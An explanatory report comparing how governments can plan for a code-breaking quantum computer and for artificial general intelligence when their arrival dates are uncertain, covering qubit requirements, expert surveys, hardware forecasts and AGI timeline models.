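# Planning for AI and Quantum Computing Breakthroughs When Their Timing Is Uncertain

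## The two breakthroughs and why their dates matter to governments

Governments are preparing for two technological breakthroughs. The first is a quantum computer able to break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. The second is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Protecting a country against either takes years, and nobody can predict when either will arrive, so governments have to start without knowing how much time they have.

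Encryption shows the difficulty most clearly. In *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, an interview published in July 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NIST cryptographer Andrew Regenscheid was asked how close we are to a quantum computer that can break current encryption. "We don't know," he answered. He was more certain that companies need years to build new encryption into their products, so an organisation that waits for the machine to appear will not finish before the damage starts.

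Planners therefore work with timelines and lead times. A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will arrive, and a good one gives probabilities over a range of years instead of a single date. Lead time is how long a protective measure takes to start working after the decision to adopt it. A government is already late if its lead time is longer than the time left before the technology arrives. For encrypted data, Mosca's inequality expresses this as simple arithmetic. Lead times for encryption are long. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order issued in June, gives US agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most sensitive systems agree on encryption keys, and until the end of 2031 for digital signatures, although the replacement methods had been ready since 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which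 audits the federal government for Congress, found in *Quantum Computing* (2026) that none of the 24 agencies it examined had fully done the preparatory work, such as listing where they use vulnerable encryption. The report, published in October, is the public version of a confidential audit from September 2025, so some agencies may have caught up since.

As of December 2026, no quantum computer can break the public-key encryption in common use. AI models already finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous mathematical conjectures that had long been open.

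### What a quantum computer would break

Encryption scrambles data with a key. If both sides must hold the same key, two strangers have no safe way to agree on one over an open line. Public-key encryption solves this by giving each side a pair of keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Data locked with one key can be opened only with the other, so a browser can set up a secret connection with a bank it has never contacted before. The keys also work as a digital signature. The owner locks a document with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check who sent it. GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024) gives examples of what an attacker could do if this protection failed: read tax records and officials' email, send a fake message from the head of an agency with a valid signature, or disrupt the supply of electricity and water.

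A private key stays private only because computing it from the public key takes too long. In RSA, one of the most common schemes, the public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. In RSA-2048, N has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that the best attack with ordinary computers needs about $2^{112}$ operations, which is too many to be practical. Elliptic-curve encryption relies on a different problem, the discrete logarithm, which is to find how many times a known operation must be repeated to get from a given start point to a given end point.

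In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor presented a way for a quantum computer to factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms. His paper *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* proved that the number of steps needed grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), a version of the attack for the proof checker Lean, defines the attacker's goal as finding a single prime factor of the number N.

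The route to that factor runs through a repeating pattern. Take N = 21 and divide successive powers of 2 by it. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, and then the same six again, so the period is 6. Now raise 2 to half that power, which gives 8. Its neighbours 7 and 9 multiply to 63, a multiple of 21, and each shares a factor with 21 (7 in one case, 3 in the other). In general, if the remainders of the powers of a number $a$ repeat with an even period $r$, then

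$$(a^{r/2} - 1)(a^{r/2} + 1)$$

is a multiple of N, and an ordinary computer can usually extract a prime from one of the brackets. If the period is odd, or the brackets yield nothing, the attacker tries another $a$. For a 617-digit N the period can itself run to hundreds of digits, and nobody has published a fast way to find it on an ordinary computer. That one step is what the quantum computer is for.

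A quantum computer holds its data in qubits, which may be single atoms or small superconducting circuits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but during a calculation a qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of the two. Measuring the qubit gives only 0 or 1, at random, with odds that depend on the weights. Because a measurement returns only one outcome, the algorithm must first make the useful outcomes likely. According to the primer in Brookings' *What to do while pursuing the promise of quantum computing*, it is a common misunderstanding that the machine tries every answer at once and prints the right one.

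Shor's algorithm finds the period with a Fourier transform, a mathematical tool that picks out the frequencies in a signal. The weights of most outcomes cancel, and the outcomes that remain reveal the period. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022), Shor recalls that he began with discrete logarithms because he knew they were related to periods and that Fourier transforms were good at finding periods. He adds that whenever someone improved the methods for either discrete logarithms or factoring, a similar improvement for the other followed reasonably quickly. Because the two problems are so closely related, one machine would threaten both RSA and elliptic curves.

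Building that machine is hard because heat, stray light or a slight vibration can disturb qubits and ruin a calculation. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one dependable qubit, called an error-corrected or logical qubit. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (March 2026), an earlier report of the same name, lists estimates of the number needed that include 300, 1,000 and 10,000. Existing devices have at most a few thousand physical qubits, while published designs for an attack need hundreds of thousands or more. Shor warned that small quantum computers might prove possible while large ones ran into fundamental difficulties.

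A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) is one large and reliable enough to break widely used public-key encryption. Specialists often define it as a machine that can break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. It would not break all encryption. The best quantum method gives a much smaller speed-up against ciphers that use one shared key, such as AES, and Żarski and colleagues note that NIST still approves even the shortest AES key.

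The remedy for the rest is post-quantum cryptography (PQC), encryption and signature methods designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. PQC runs on ordinary hardware, and common software such as OpenSSL and Java now supports it. NIST finished its first three PQC standards in August 2024. Confidence that these methods are "quantum-resistant" comes from years of failed attempts to find a better attack, since no proof rules one out.

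An adversary can copy encrypted data today and store it until a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) can decrypt it, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". Even a perfect remedy cannot protect data that has already been copied. A stolen card number will be worthless by the time a CRQC exists, but a list of informants or a patient's medical history may still be sensitive. For such data, the harm begins when the adversary makes the copy.

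### What would count as AGI

No comparable specification exists for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes AGI as a family of related concepts rather than one threshold. AI models drafted most of the study's text under the researchers' direction. Its own definition is close to the one at the start of this section. Under other definitions, AGI is AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, AI that can carry out nearly all AI research without people, or AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold. ESPAS's *Artificial intelligence, quantum and cybersecurity by 2040*, a foresight paper from the European Union's institutions that treats both technologies together, defines AGI as AI that can perform any complex intellectual task a human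 can.

A system could pass one of these tests and fail another, and the choice of test affects both forecasts and policy advice. In one survey, AI researchers' median date for machines having actually taken over human jobs was 69 years later than their median date for machines being able to do them. Sarma and colleagues also cite wargames from 2024 in which the players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

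Governments also worry about several different harms from AGI: mass unemployment, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control of the systems themselves. These harms need different responses, since a retraining programme, for example, does nothing against a pathogen. An agency therefore can't complete its preparations for AGI by adopting a single standard, as it could with PQC.

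| | Cryptographically relevant quantum computer | Artificial general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| How precise is the definition? | One task, such as breaking RSA-2048 within 24 hours | Several rival definitions and no agreed test |
| Is there a known remedy? | Yes, standardised PQC, though replacing old encryption takes years | No single one; each harm needs its own |
| Can harm begin before the event? | Yes, through data that adversaries copy now | Yes, through dangerous abilities in systems short of AGI |
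| Who would see it happen? | Its owner, who may have reason to hide it | Probably its developer first; outsiders may dispute the claim |
| Is the technology in wide use already? | No, only experimental and early commercial machines | Yes, less general AI is in everyday use |

The first row makes quantum policy look a little better defined than it is. When GAO reviewed the US strategy documents in 2024, it found that none of them defined when a quantum computer becomes cryptographically relevant, for example by stating which key sizes it must break and how long it may take. The omission matters because a machine that needs a month to break each key would endanger an intelligence archive long before it endangered ordinary card payments. An agency can supply the missing definition in a sentence, but nobody can do the same for AGI, because people who want different definitions are worried about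 different things.

Either breakthrough could happen before the public learns of it. A state that could read its rivals' messages with a quantum computer would gain most by keeping that ability secret. An AI company has commercial reasons to announce a success, but it may also keep a strong system in-house, and broad abilities are hard to establish in a laboratory test. A government that waits for a public announcement of either breakthrough before acting could therefore start late.

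### Capability, deployment and social effect

Forecasters often mix up three events when they predict "arrival". The first is capability, when a system can first do something, probably inside the organisation that built it. The second is deployment, when people build that capability into products and everyday work. The third is social effect, when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. Sarma and colleagues draw this distinction for AI. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

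The gap between a breakthrough and its economic effects can be long. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. That history is a poor guide to AI, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch) and a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment. A labour ministry still has some chance to watch the economy and adjust, though perhaps in less time than the electrical precedent suggests. A security agency has no such chance if a system can help an attacker before it goes on sale.

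The same division applies to quantum computers, though it is less familiar there. The capability would exist on the day a laboratory first factors an RSA-2048 number. Deployment might mean an intelligence service breaking keys every week, and the social effect would follow when banks and courts could no longer trust digital signatures. These stages matter a good deal for forgery, since an attacker can't forge a signature this way without a working machine. They matter less for secrecy, because attackers can copy encrypted data before any of these stages and decrypt it once they have a machine.

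### Risk and deep uncertainty

Planners use the term "risk" when they have probabilities good enough to calculate with. They use "deep uncertainty" when the parties do not know the probabilities, or cannot agree on them or on the model that would give them. The date of a CRQC is closer to risk. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* surveyed 26 experts, whose answers put the chance of a CRQC within ten years at between 28 and 49 percent.

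That is a wide range from a small panel, but a planner can use it. Suppose that new encryption would cost a ministry an amount $C$ and would save it a loss $L$ if the machine arrives within the decade. With a probability $p$ of arrival, the change pays when $pL > C$, or in other words when the loss is more than $1/p$ times the cost. At 28 percent that threshold is about 3.6, and at 49 percent it is about 2. A ministry that stands to lose ten times the cost should act whichever end of the range is right, and the experts' disagreement affects the decision only where the ratio lies between 2 and 3.6. (The calculation leaves out what is lost if the machine comes later, which strengthens the case for acting.)

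The calculation is barely possible for AGI, because the parties do not agree on which event $p$ refers to and $L$ covers harms as different as unemployment and a pandemic. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Experts disagree even on narrow questions. In a 2025 survey that the RAND researchers cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous questions in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 percent.

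The two cases overlap. GAO attributes the spread in quantum estimates partly to uncertainty about how fast the number of qubits will grow and how many an attack will need. A survey can collect informed opinion on both questions, but it cannot show how many qubits a secret government laboratory has.

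## Estimating when a code-breaking quantum computer will exist

The date depends mainly on how many qubits an attack needs and how many a machine can supply. The gap is narrowing as researchers find attacks that need fewer qubits and engineers build larger machines. Once a machine has enough raw qubits, engineers will still need time to make it fault-tolerant, meaning able to correct its errors fast enough to finish a long calculation.

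### Two curves and a delay

Suppose an attack needs $R$ physical qubits today and researchers halve that figure every $h$ years. The best machine has $S$ qubits, and engineers double that every $d$ years. The curves cross after

$$t = \frac{\log_2(R/S)}{1/d + 1/h}$$

years. The top of the fraction is the number of doublings needed to close the gap, and the bottom is the number of doublings that the two groups achieve between them each year.

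The best 2025 estimate of the requirement, $R$, for breaking RSA-2048 is roughly 1 million physical qubits. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026) puts the best machines at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, so this calculation uses 1,000 for the supply, $S$. The gap is a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. If the supply doubles every two years and the requirement halves every eight, the gap shrinks by 0.625 of a doubling a year and closes after 16 years, in 2042. Allowing five more years to make the machine fault-tolerant moves the date to 2047.

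These inputs are only illustrative. In the table, one input changes at a time, mostly to the ends of the ranges in Gershteyn and Alber's forecast.

| Assumption changed | Curves cross | Machine works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2042 | 2047 |
| Supply doubles every year | 2035 | 2040 |
| Supply doubles every 2.5 years | 2045 | 2050 |
| Requirement halves every 4 years | 2039 | 2044 |
| Requirement halves every 20 years | 2044 | 2049 |
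| Requirement halves every 1.5 years | 2035 | 2040 |
| An attack needs only 100,000 qubits today | 2037 | 2042 |
| Delay of 2 years | 2042 | 2044 |
| Delay of 12 years | 2042 | 2054 |

With the starting assumptions, each factor of two shifts the date by 1.6 years, whichever curve it comes from. A paper that cuts the requirement tenfold brings the date forward by about five years, less than one might expect from the headlines. The delay matters just as much, but nobody has measured it because nobody has yet built a fault-tolerant machine on this scale.

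The row with a halving every 1.5 years matches the historical pace. According to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026), estimates for RSA-2048 fell from about a billion physical qubits in 2010 to about a million in 2025, which is ten halvings in 15 years. Gershteyn and Alber assume the requirement halves only every 4 to 20 years. Some slowdown is plausible. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) points out that such estimates cannot drop indefinitely, and that researchers have studied attacks on RSA for so long that these attacks may be closer to optimal than those on elliptic curves. But a range that starts at four years excludes the recent trend, which makes the resulting dates later.

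### How many qubits an attack needs

To design an attack, researchers first work out how many logical qubits and operations the algorithm needs. They then choose an error-correcting code, which largely determines how many physical qubits each logical qubit requires. Improvements in either step can reduce the resources the attack needs.

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that 20 million noisy qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in eight hours. Gidney's 2025 design needs fewer than a million under the same hardware assumptions. He reduced the number by using an algorithm that needs fewer qubits, storing idle qubits more densely, and letting the attack take days instead of hours.

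Both designs use the surface code, in which qubits sit on a flat grid and each interacts only with its four neighbours. Engineers like it because they can already build small versions. On Google's 105-qubit Willow chip, each increase in the code's size roughly halved the error rate. Its drawback is that it needs a great many physical qubits for each logical qubit.

A newer family, quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes, encodes far more logical qubits in the same number of physical qubits but needs connections between qubits that are far apart. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, used such codes to bring the requirement for RSA-2048 below 100,000 physical qubits. They make the same assumptions as Gidney about error rate and speed (one error per thousand operations, a round of error correction every microsecond and a control system that reacts within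 10 microseconds), but their design needs different wiring. Babbush and colleagues note that each qubit would need ten connections, which cannot all lie in a flat layer, and that nobody has yet simulated these codes extensively or found an efficient decoder for them (the conventional software that works out from each round of checks which errors have occurred). They also put the running time at nearly a month. Most of them work at Google, which builds flat-grid chips, so they are not neutral. But they seem right in their main point that a half-million-qubit machine with simple wiring may be easier to build than a smaller one with wiring that nobody has made work.

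Neutral atoms offer another route, because lasers can bring distant atoms together. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* describes a machine of several hundred thousand atoms. According to the paper, qLDPC codes could bring the count below 100,000, but decoding them currently takes 30 to 100 milliseconds, thousands of times longer than the reaction time in the designs above. One compromise it proposes is to store data in qLDPC codes and calculate in the surface code.

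| Design | Target | Physical qubits | Connections | Time per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface code, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | Flat grid, four per qubit | 8 hours |
| Surface code, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Flat grid, four per qubit | Under a week |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Not flat, ten per qubit | Nearly a month |
| Google, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Flat grid, four per qubit | 18 to 23 minutes |

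All four rows assume an error rate of one in a thousand. Of the three RSA designs, only the oldest clearly finishes an attack within the 24 hours allowed by the usual definition of a CRQC. Part of the drop from 20 million qubits to 100,000 therefore comes from letting the attack run longer. A machine that slow would still threaten stored messages but would pose little threat to live transactions.

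### Elliptic curves may fall first

Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller machine can break them. Babbush and colleagues designed two attacks on the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that take up most of the running time. The other needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Either would run on fewer than half a million physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than the previous estimate.

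At 10 microseconds per gate, plus 50% for overhead, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes to run. Half of this work does not depend on the victim's key, so an attacker can do it in advance and finish about nine minutes after seeing the key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so the attacker could sometimes redirect the money before the payment is recorded.

The number of qubits alone doesn't tell a planner how quickly a machine could break a code, because speed also depends heavily on the hardware and the algorithm. Operations on trapped ions and neutral atoms are about 100 to 1,000 times slower than on superconducting circuits, which would stretch 18 minutes to between 30 hours and 12 days. An earlier design by Chevignard and colleagues needs only 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, which would take over two weeks at the speed assumed in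 the 18-minute estimate.

Some estimates remain far higher. Gershteyn and Alber cite a 2022 calculation that breaking the same curve within an hour would take about 317 million physical qubits. Much of the gap between that figure and half a million comes from later improvements, but the estimate also depends heavily on the time limit assumed for the attack.

### What experts expect

Since 2019 Mosca and Piani have run a yearly survey for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies risks to the financial industry. They ask specialists how likely it is that, within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, someone will build a quantum computer that can factor a 2048-bit number in under 24 hours. The question's wording has not changed.

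The experts choose one of seven probability bands rather than giving an exact figure. The bands vary in width, with "extremely unlikely" meaning below 1 percent and "about 50%" covering 30 to 70 percent. Mosca and Piani average the answers twice, using the top of each chosen band for what they call the optimistic reading and the bottom for the pessimistic reading. The counts in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* show how this works for the ten-year question.

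| Answer | Experts | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 4 | 0% | 1% |
| Below 5% | 11 | 1% | 5% |
| Below 30% | 7 | 5% | 30% |
| About 50% | 5 | 30% | 70% |
| Above 70% | 3 | 70% | 95% |
| Above 95% | 2 | 95% | 99% |
| Above 99% | 0 | 99% | 100% |

The 32 experts' average estimate is 19 percent on the pessimistic reading and 34 percent on the optimistic one. The gap between them comes from the width of the bands and is not a margin of error. Individual experts disagreed much more, with almost half putting the chance below 5 percent and two putting it above 95 percent.

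The labels "optimistic" and "conservative" cause confusion. An "optimistic" estimate here is one in which the machine comes early, which physicists would welcome but which would harm anyone with secrets to protect. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein complained about this in the mailing-list thread *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"* (2025), saying that he had to translate the terms for his own talks. The study was published by Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, and a co-author had to explain in the same thread that a "conservative" estimate meant a CRQC within 16 years with high probability.

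The ten-year results have risen with each recent edition, while the panel has shrunk from nearly fifty experts in the *2021 Quantum Threat Timeline Report* (*Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022*; *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*).

| Edition | Experts | Chance of a CRQC within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 10–27% |
| 2023 | 37 | 31% (optimistic reading) |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% |
| 2025 (dated March 2026) | 26 | 28–49% |

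Some of this rise is automatic, because each edition's ten-year window ends a year later than the one before. In the 2024 report, Mosca and Piani lined up the surveys by calendar year and found them roughly consistent. The latest jump, 15 points on the optimistic reading, is harder to explain this way. The largest step between neighbouring bands adds 40 points to one expert's optimistic figure, or about 1.5 points to the average of 26 experts, so ten people would have to move up by that step to produce the jump. That is more than the two or three who, according to Marin Ivezic, a quantum-security consultant who reviewed the 2025 edition in April 2026, can produce a dramatic change in so small a panel by changing bands. Departures alone could not explain the jump either, since the 2024 panel without its six most sceptical members would have averaged only 42 percent. Either many of the experts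 changed their minds or the membership changed a good deal.

Ivezic's other criticisms are stronger. The experts answered before the Pinnacle design and Google's elliptic-curve estimate came out. None of the 26 experts works in China, although the panel sees China as the most likely challenger to North America. The surveys of 2019 to 2021 also gave higher odds for the mid-2030s than the next two did, so some of the recent rise may be a return to earlier views.

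The 2024 report declares a conflict of interest. Mosca co-founded and runs evolutionQ, which sells quantum-safe products and services, and Piani works there. The experts supply the probabilities, but the company's staff choose whom to invite and describe the results as showing a possibly "intolerable" risk. Readers can use the raw counts without accepting that description. Ivezic sells advice in the same market and promotes his own way of tracking progress, so the same caution applies to him.

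### Combining the surveys with hardware trends

*Quantum Horizon*, published in June 2026, has its own version of the two-curve calculation. Gershteyn and Alber ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with randomly varied inputs and counts the outcomes. There are four inputs:

- the number of qubits an attack needs, halving every 4 to 20 years
- the size of the best machine, doubling every 1 to 2.5 years
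- a delay of 2 to 12 years before raw qubits work as a fault-tolerant machine
- the expert surveys, which count for half of the final forecast

The forecast has two peaks, because the surveys centre on 2038 to 2040 and the hardware model on about 2052. Combined, they give about a one-in-six chance of a CRQC by 2035, about 30 percent by 2040 and about 60 percent by 2050. The median, around 2046, falls in the dip between the peaks, so Gershteyn and Alber advise against treating it as a best guess.

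They found no principled reason for weighting the surveys at one half. When they varied the weight from a quarter to three quarters, the chance by 2035 went from 8 to 24 percent, or from about one in twelve to about one in four. Those two results reveal what each half contributes. If $w$ is the weight of the surveys, the combined chance is

$$w\,p_{\text{survey}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{hardware}}$$

and the only values that fit both results are about 32 percent for the surveys and about zero for the hardware. The one-in-six figure for 2035 is thus the experts' opinion cut in half. It cannot count as independent support for the surveys, and a planner who already uses them learns little about the next decade by adding it.

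The hardware model gives dates more than a decade later than the surveys do, and its input ranges help explain why. In the worked example, setting the supply, the requirement and the delay to the fastest values that Gershteyn and Alber allow gives a working machine in 2036, so a model with those limits can hardly produce a CRQC by 2035. If the requirement kept halving every year and a half, the same calculation would give 2034. The difference in targets doesn't explain the gap. The surveys ask about RSA-2048 and the hardware model is about elliptic curves, which are easier to break, so that difference should make the model's dates earlier.

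The experts may also expect sudden progress that a smooth curve cannot represent. Stephanie Simmons argued in the 2022 survey that the real challenge is to make the cost of each additional good qubit fall to almost nothing, after which the pace "will change completely". Babbush and colleagues similarly describe quantum computing as a young industry in which several kinds of hardware still compete and progress comes in jumps, for example when engineers get error rates low enough for an error-correcting code to work or learn to link separate modules. If so, a model based on the number of physical qubits will underestimate progress until shortly before a code-breaking machine exists. However, many of the surveyed experts are trying to build these machines, and people tend to be hopeful about their own projects.

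Neither method has a track record to judge it by, because no one has yet built a CRQC. But the hardware model's near-zero figure for 2035 looks too low, because it depends on the requirement falling much more slowly than it has so far, and because several companies plan to build large fault-tolerant machines before then.

(Gershteyn and Alber have both held Bitcoin and Ether, whose value would suffer if investors feared an early CRQC.)

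### Company roadmaps and DARPA's check on them

IBM's roadmap includes a machine with 200 logical qubits in 2029 and one with 2,000 from 2033. The second would have more logical qubits than Google's attack on elliptic curves needs, and more than the 1,730 that Chevignard and colleagues calculated for breaking RSA-2048. It would also have to run tens of millions of operations without a fatal error, and the qubit count doesn't show whether it could. Google aims to replace its own vulnerable encryption by 2029.

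Experiments so far have produced far fewer logical qubits than a code-breaking quantum computer would need. Gershteyn and Alber list 96 logical qubits made from 448 atoms, in an experiment by Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra, and 48 made from 98 ions in Quantinuum's Helios. Logical qubits from different machines are hard to compare because they can use very different numbers of physical qubits. Helios uses about two for each logical qubit, while Google's attack design allows roughly 400. The extra qubits suppress errors for long enough to finish the calculation, so although Helios has 4 percent as many logical qubits as the design, it is not 4 percent of the way to a code-breaking machine.

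A roadmap gives a date without a probability, and a company that needs investors has reason to choose an early date. Governments have therefore looked for someone to check the plans. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether any company can build a useful quantum computer by 2033, meaning one whose results are worth more than it costs to run. Companies first present a design, then a detailed development plan, and those that pass both stages submit hardware for testing.

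DARPA's 2033 date is better read as the deadline in a test that companies may fail, although some commentators treat it as a date the agency has confirmed. A machine could also be useful without being a CRQC, since a chemical company might pay for calculations that need fewer logical qubits than breaking a key. The programme is valuable because its reviewers can see confidential engineering data that survey respondents and outside modellers don't have. If the reviewers passed several companies at the hardware stage, that would be better evidence for an early date than any roadmap.

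### Progress may become secret

All of these estimates rely on published work, and researchers may publish less as a CRQC gets closer. This has already started with Babbush and colleagues, who published the size of their elliptic-curve attack but withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for running it. Google's earlier papers on RSA had given full details. Instead of the circuits, the team released a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why. It lets outsiders confirm that the team has a circuit of the stated size for the hardest part of the attack, and that the circuit gave correct results on 9,000 random inputs.

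They expect hardware developers to become more secretive too, as their machines approach commercial value. Lower requirements also make it easier for others to join late, perhaps with stolen designs. They think the first sign of a CRQC might even be a theft of cryptocurrency.

Small public demonstrations may give little warning. Some researchers have proposed tracking progress by the length of the elliptic-curve keys that quantum computers can break, from 6 bits up to 256. Babbush and colleagues object that a team could solve all of its scaling problems before it breaks a 32-bit key, and might then reach 256 bits very soon afterward. They also doubt that a team with the most advanced methods would publish an attack.

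A code-breaking quantum computer would be hard to build in complete secrecy. Companies need publicity to raise money, and a machine with half a million qubits requires suppliers, specialist staff and a large building. But a state can pay for such a project without investors. Mosca and Piani asked about covert work in their 2025 survey, and most of the 22 experts who answered thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more. Just over a quarter said more than three. A planner who shares that worry should make any date based on published research earlier by a similar amount.

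## Estimating when human-level AI will arrive

Physicists can calculate roughly how many qubits it would take to break RSA-2048. Nobody has an equivalent figure for human-level AI, so forecasters either ask informed people for dates or extrapolate trends in existing systems. Their published dates range from 2027 to 2116, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions.

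### Surveys of researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers in 2023, with 2,778 participants, and published it in a journal in 2025. Each participant gave three years, each with a probability that human-level AI would arrive by then, for example 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2090. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, then merge the curves into one. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The headline date is the year when the merged curve reaches 50 percent, which may differ from the year a typical researcher would name.

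*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some participants when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The survey asked other participants when "full automation of labour" would arrive, meaning that machines can do the same for every occupation. Their forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

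Grace's team told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues nonetheless attribute the later date for full automation to the need for deployment as well as capability, a common reading. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every job, and the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers have no firm date in mind and respond to whatever picture the question brings up. Smaller wording changes, with the definition held constant, move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

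Survey results have also shifted unevenly over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives a date of 2060 for human-level machine intelligence from a 2019 survey, almost the same as the 2058 from 2016. People who answered both surveys moved their estimate from 2062 to 2076. The overall estimate was 2060 again in a 2022 survey, then 2047 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT.

A newer panel uses a more exact target. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation,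 and that costs at most five times as much to run as human labour. In April and May 2026, the median forecast for AGI's arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. On that assumption, experts gave a 25 percent chance of AGI before 2039 and a 75 percent chance before 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, reaching 50 percent in the late 2050s. The dates are also for when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it is built.

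### Forecasting platforms

Anyone can enter probabilities for a range of dates on the website Metaculus, which combines them into a community forecast and scores forecasters when a question is settled. The median date for AGI in that forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Traders on prediction markets bet on the answer instead.

Both kinds of platform need a question that someone can eventually settle, so they replace "AGI" with a list of concrete tests. Sarma and colleagues note that such a list is usually easier to satisfy than the broad idea, which makes the forecast date earlier. Markets are also weaker on distant questions, because few traders will lock up their money for years, and a rich trader with an interest in the answer can move the price.

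### Models built on computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the brain's computing power and, from that, the computation needed to train an equally able AI. Cotra then projected when a developer could afford that much computation, given trends in chip prices, budgets and algorithmic efficiency. The median date was about 2050. Analysts who have put newer data into such models get dates around 2030. The research group Epoch built a related model that uses scaling laws, the measured relation between computation and performance, instead of estimates based on the brain. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that the model's default inputs give a median date of 2036 for AI with an economic impact like that of the Industrial Revolution.

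The core of these models is one line of arithmetic. If training needs an amount of computation $C$, the largest training run so far used $C_0$, and the largest run grows by a factor $g$ each year, the wait is

$$t = \frac{\log(C/C_0)}{\log g}$$

years. The largest runs have grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, a thousandfold error in $C$ shifts the date by about four years. If budgets stopped growing and only chips improved, doubling in power every two years, the same error would shift it by 20. Estimates of the brain's computing power do differ by factors of this size, so the forecast depends heavily on how long companies keep spending more.

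More fundamentally, nobody has shown that a system trained with $C$ would match a person. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and cannot plan. If he is right, no value of $C$ is large enough for current designs, and the formula gives no date.

### Extending the trend in task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

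METR also publishes a stricter horizon that requires 80 percent success. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes on it in spring 2026. The table extends that figure at Greenblatt's slowest and fastest rates, assuming both horizons grow equally fast.

| Length of task done with 80% success | Doubling every 210 days | Doubling every 135 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | Early 2027 | Late 2026 |
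| A working week (40 hours) | 2028 | 2027 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 2029 | 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 2031 | 2029 |

Even the slow column puts the eight-hour mark earlier than FRI's median expert, who forecast 2030. Superforecasters forecast 2028. The method's advantage is that every new model provides a data point, and anyone can check whether the trend has held.

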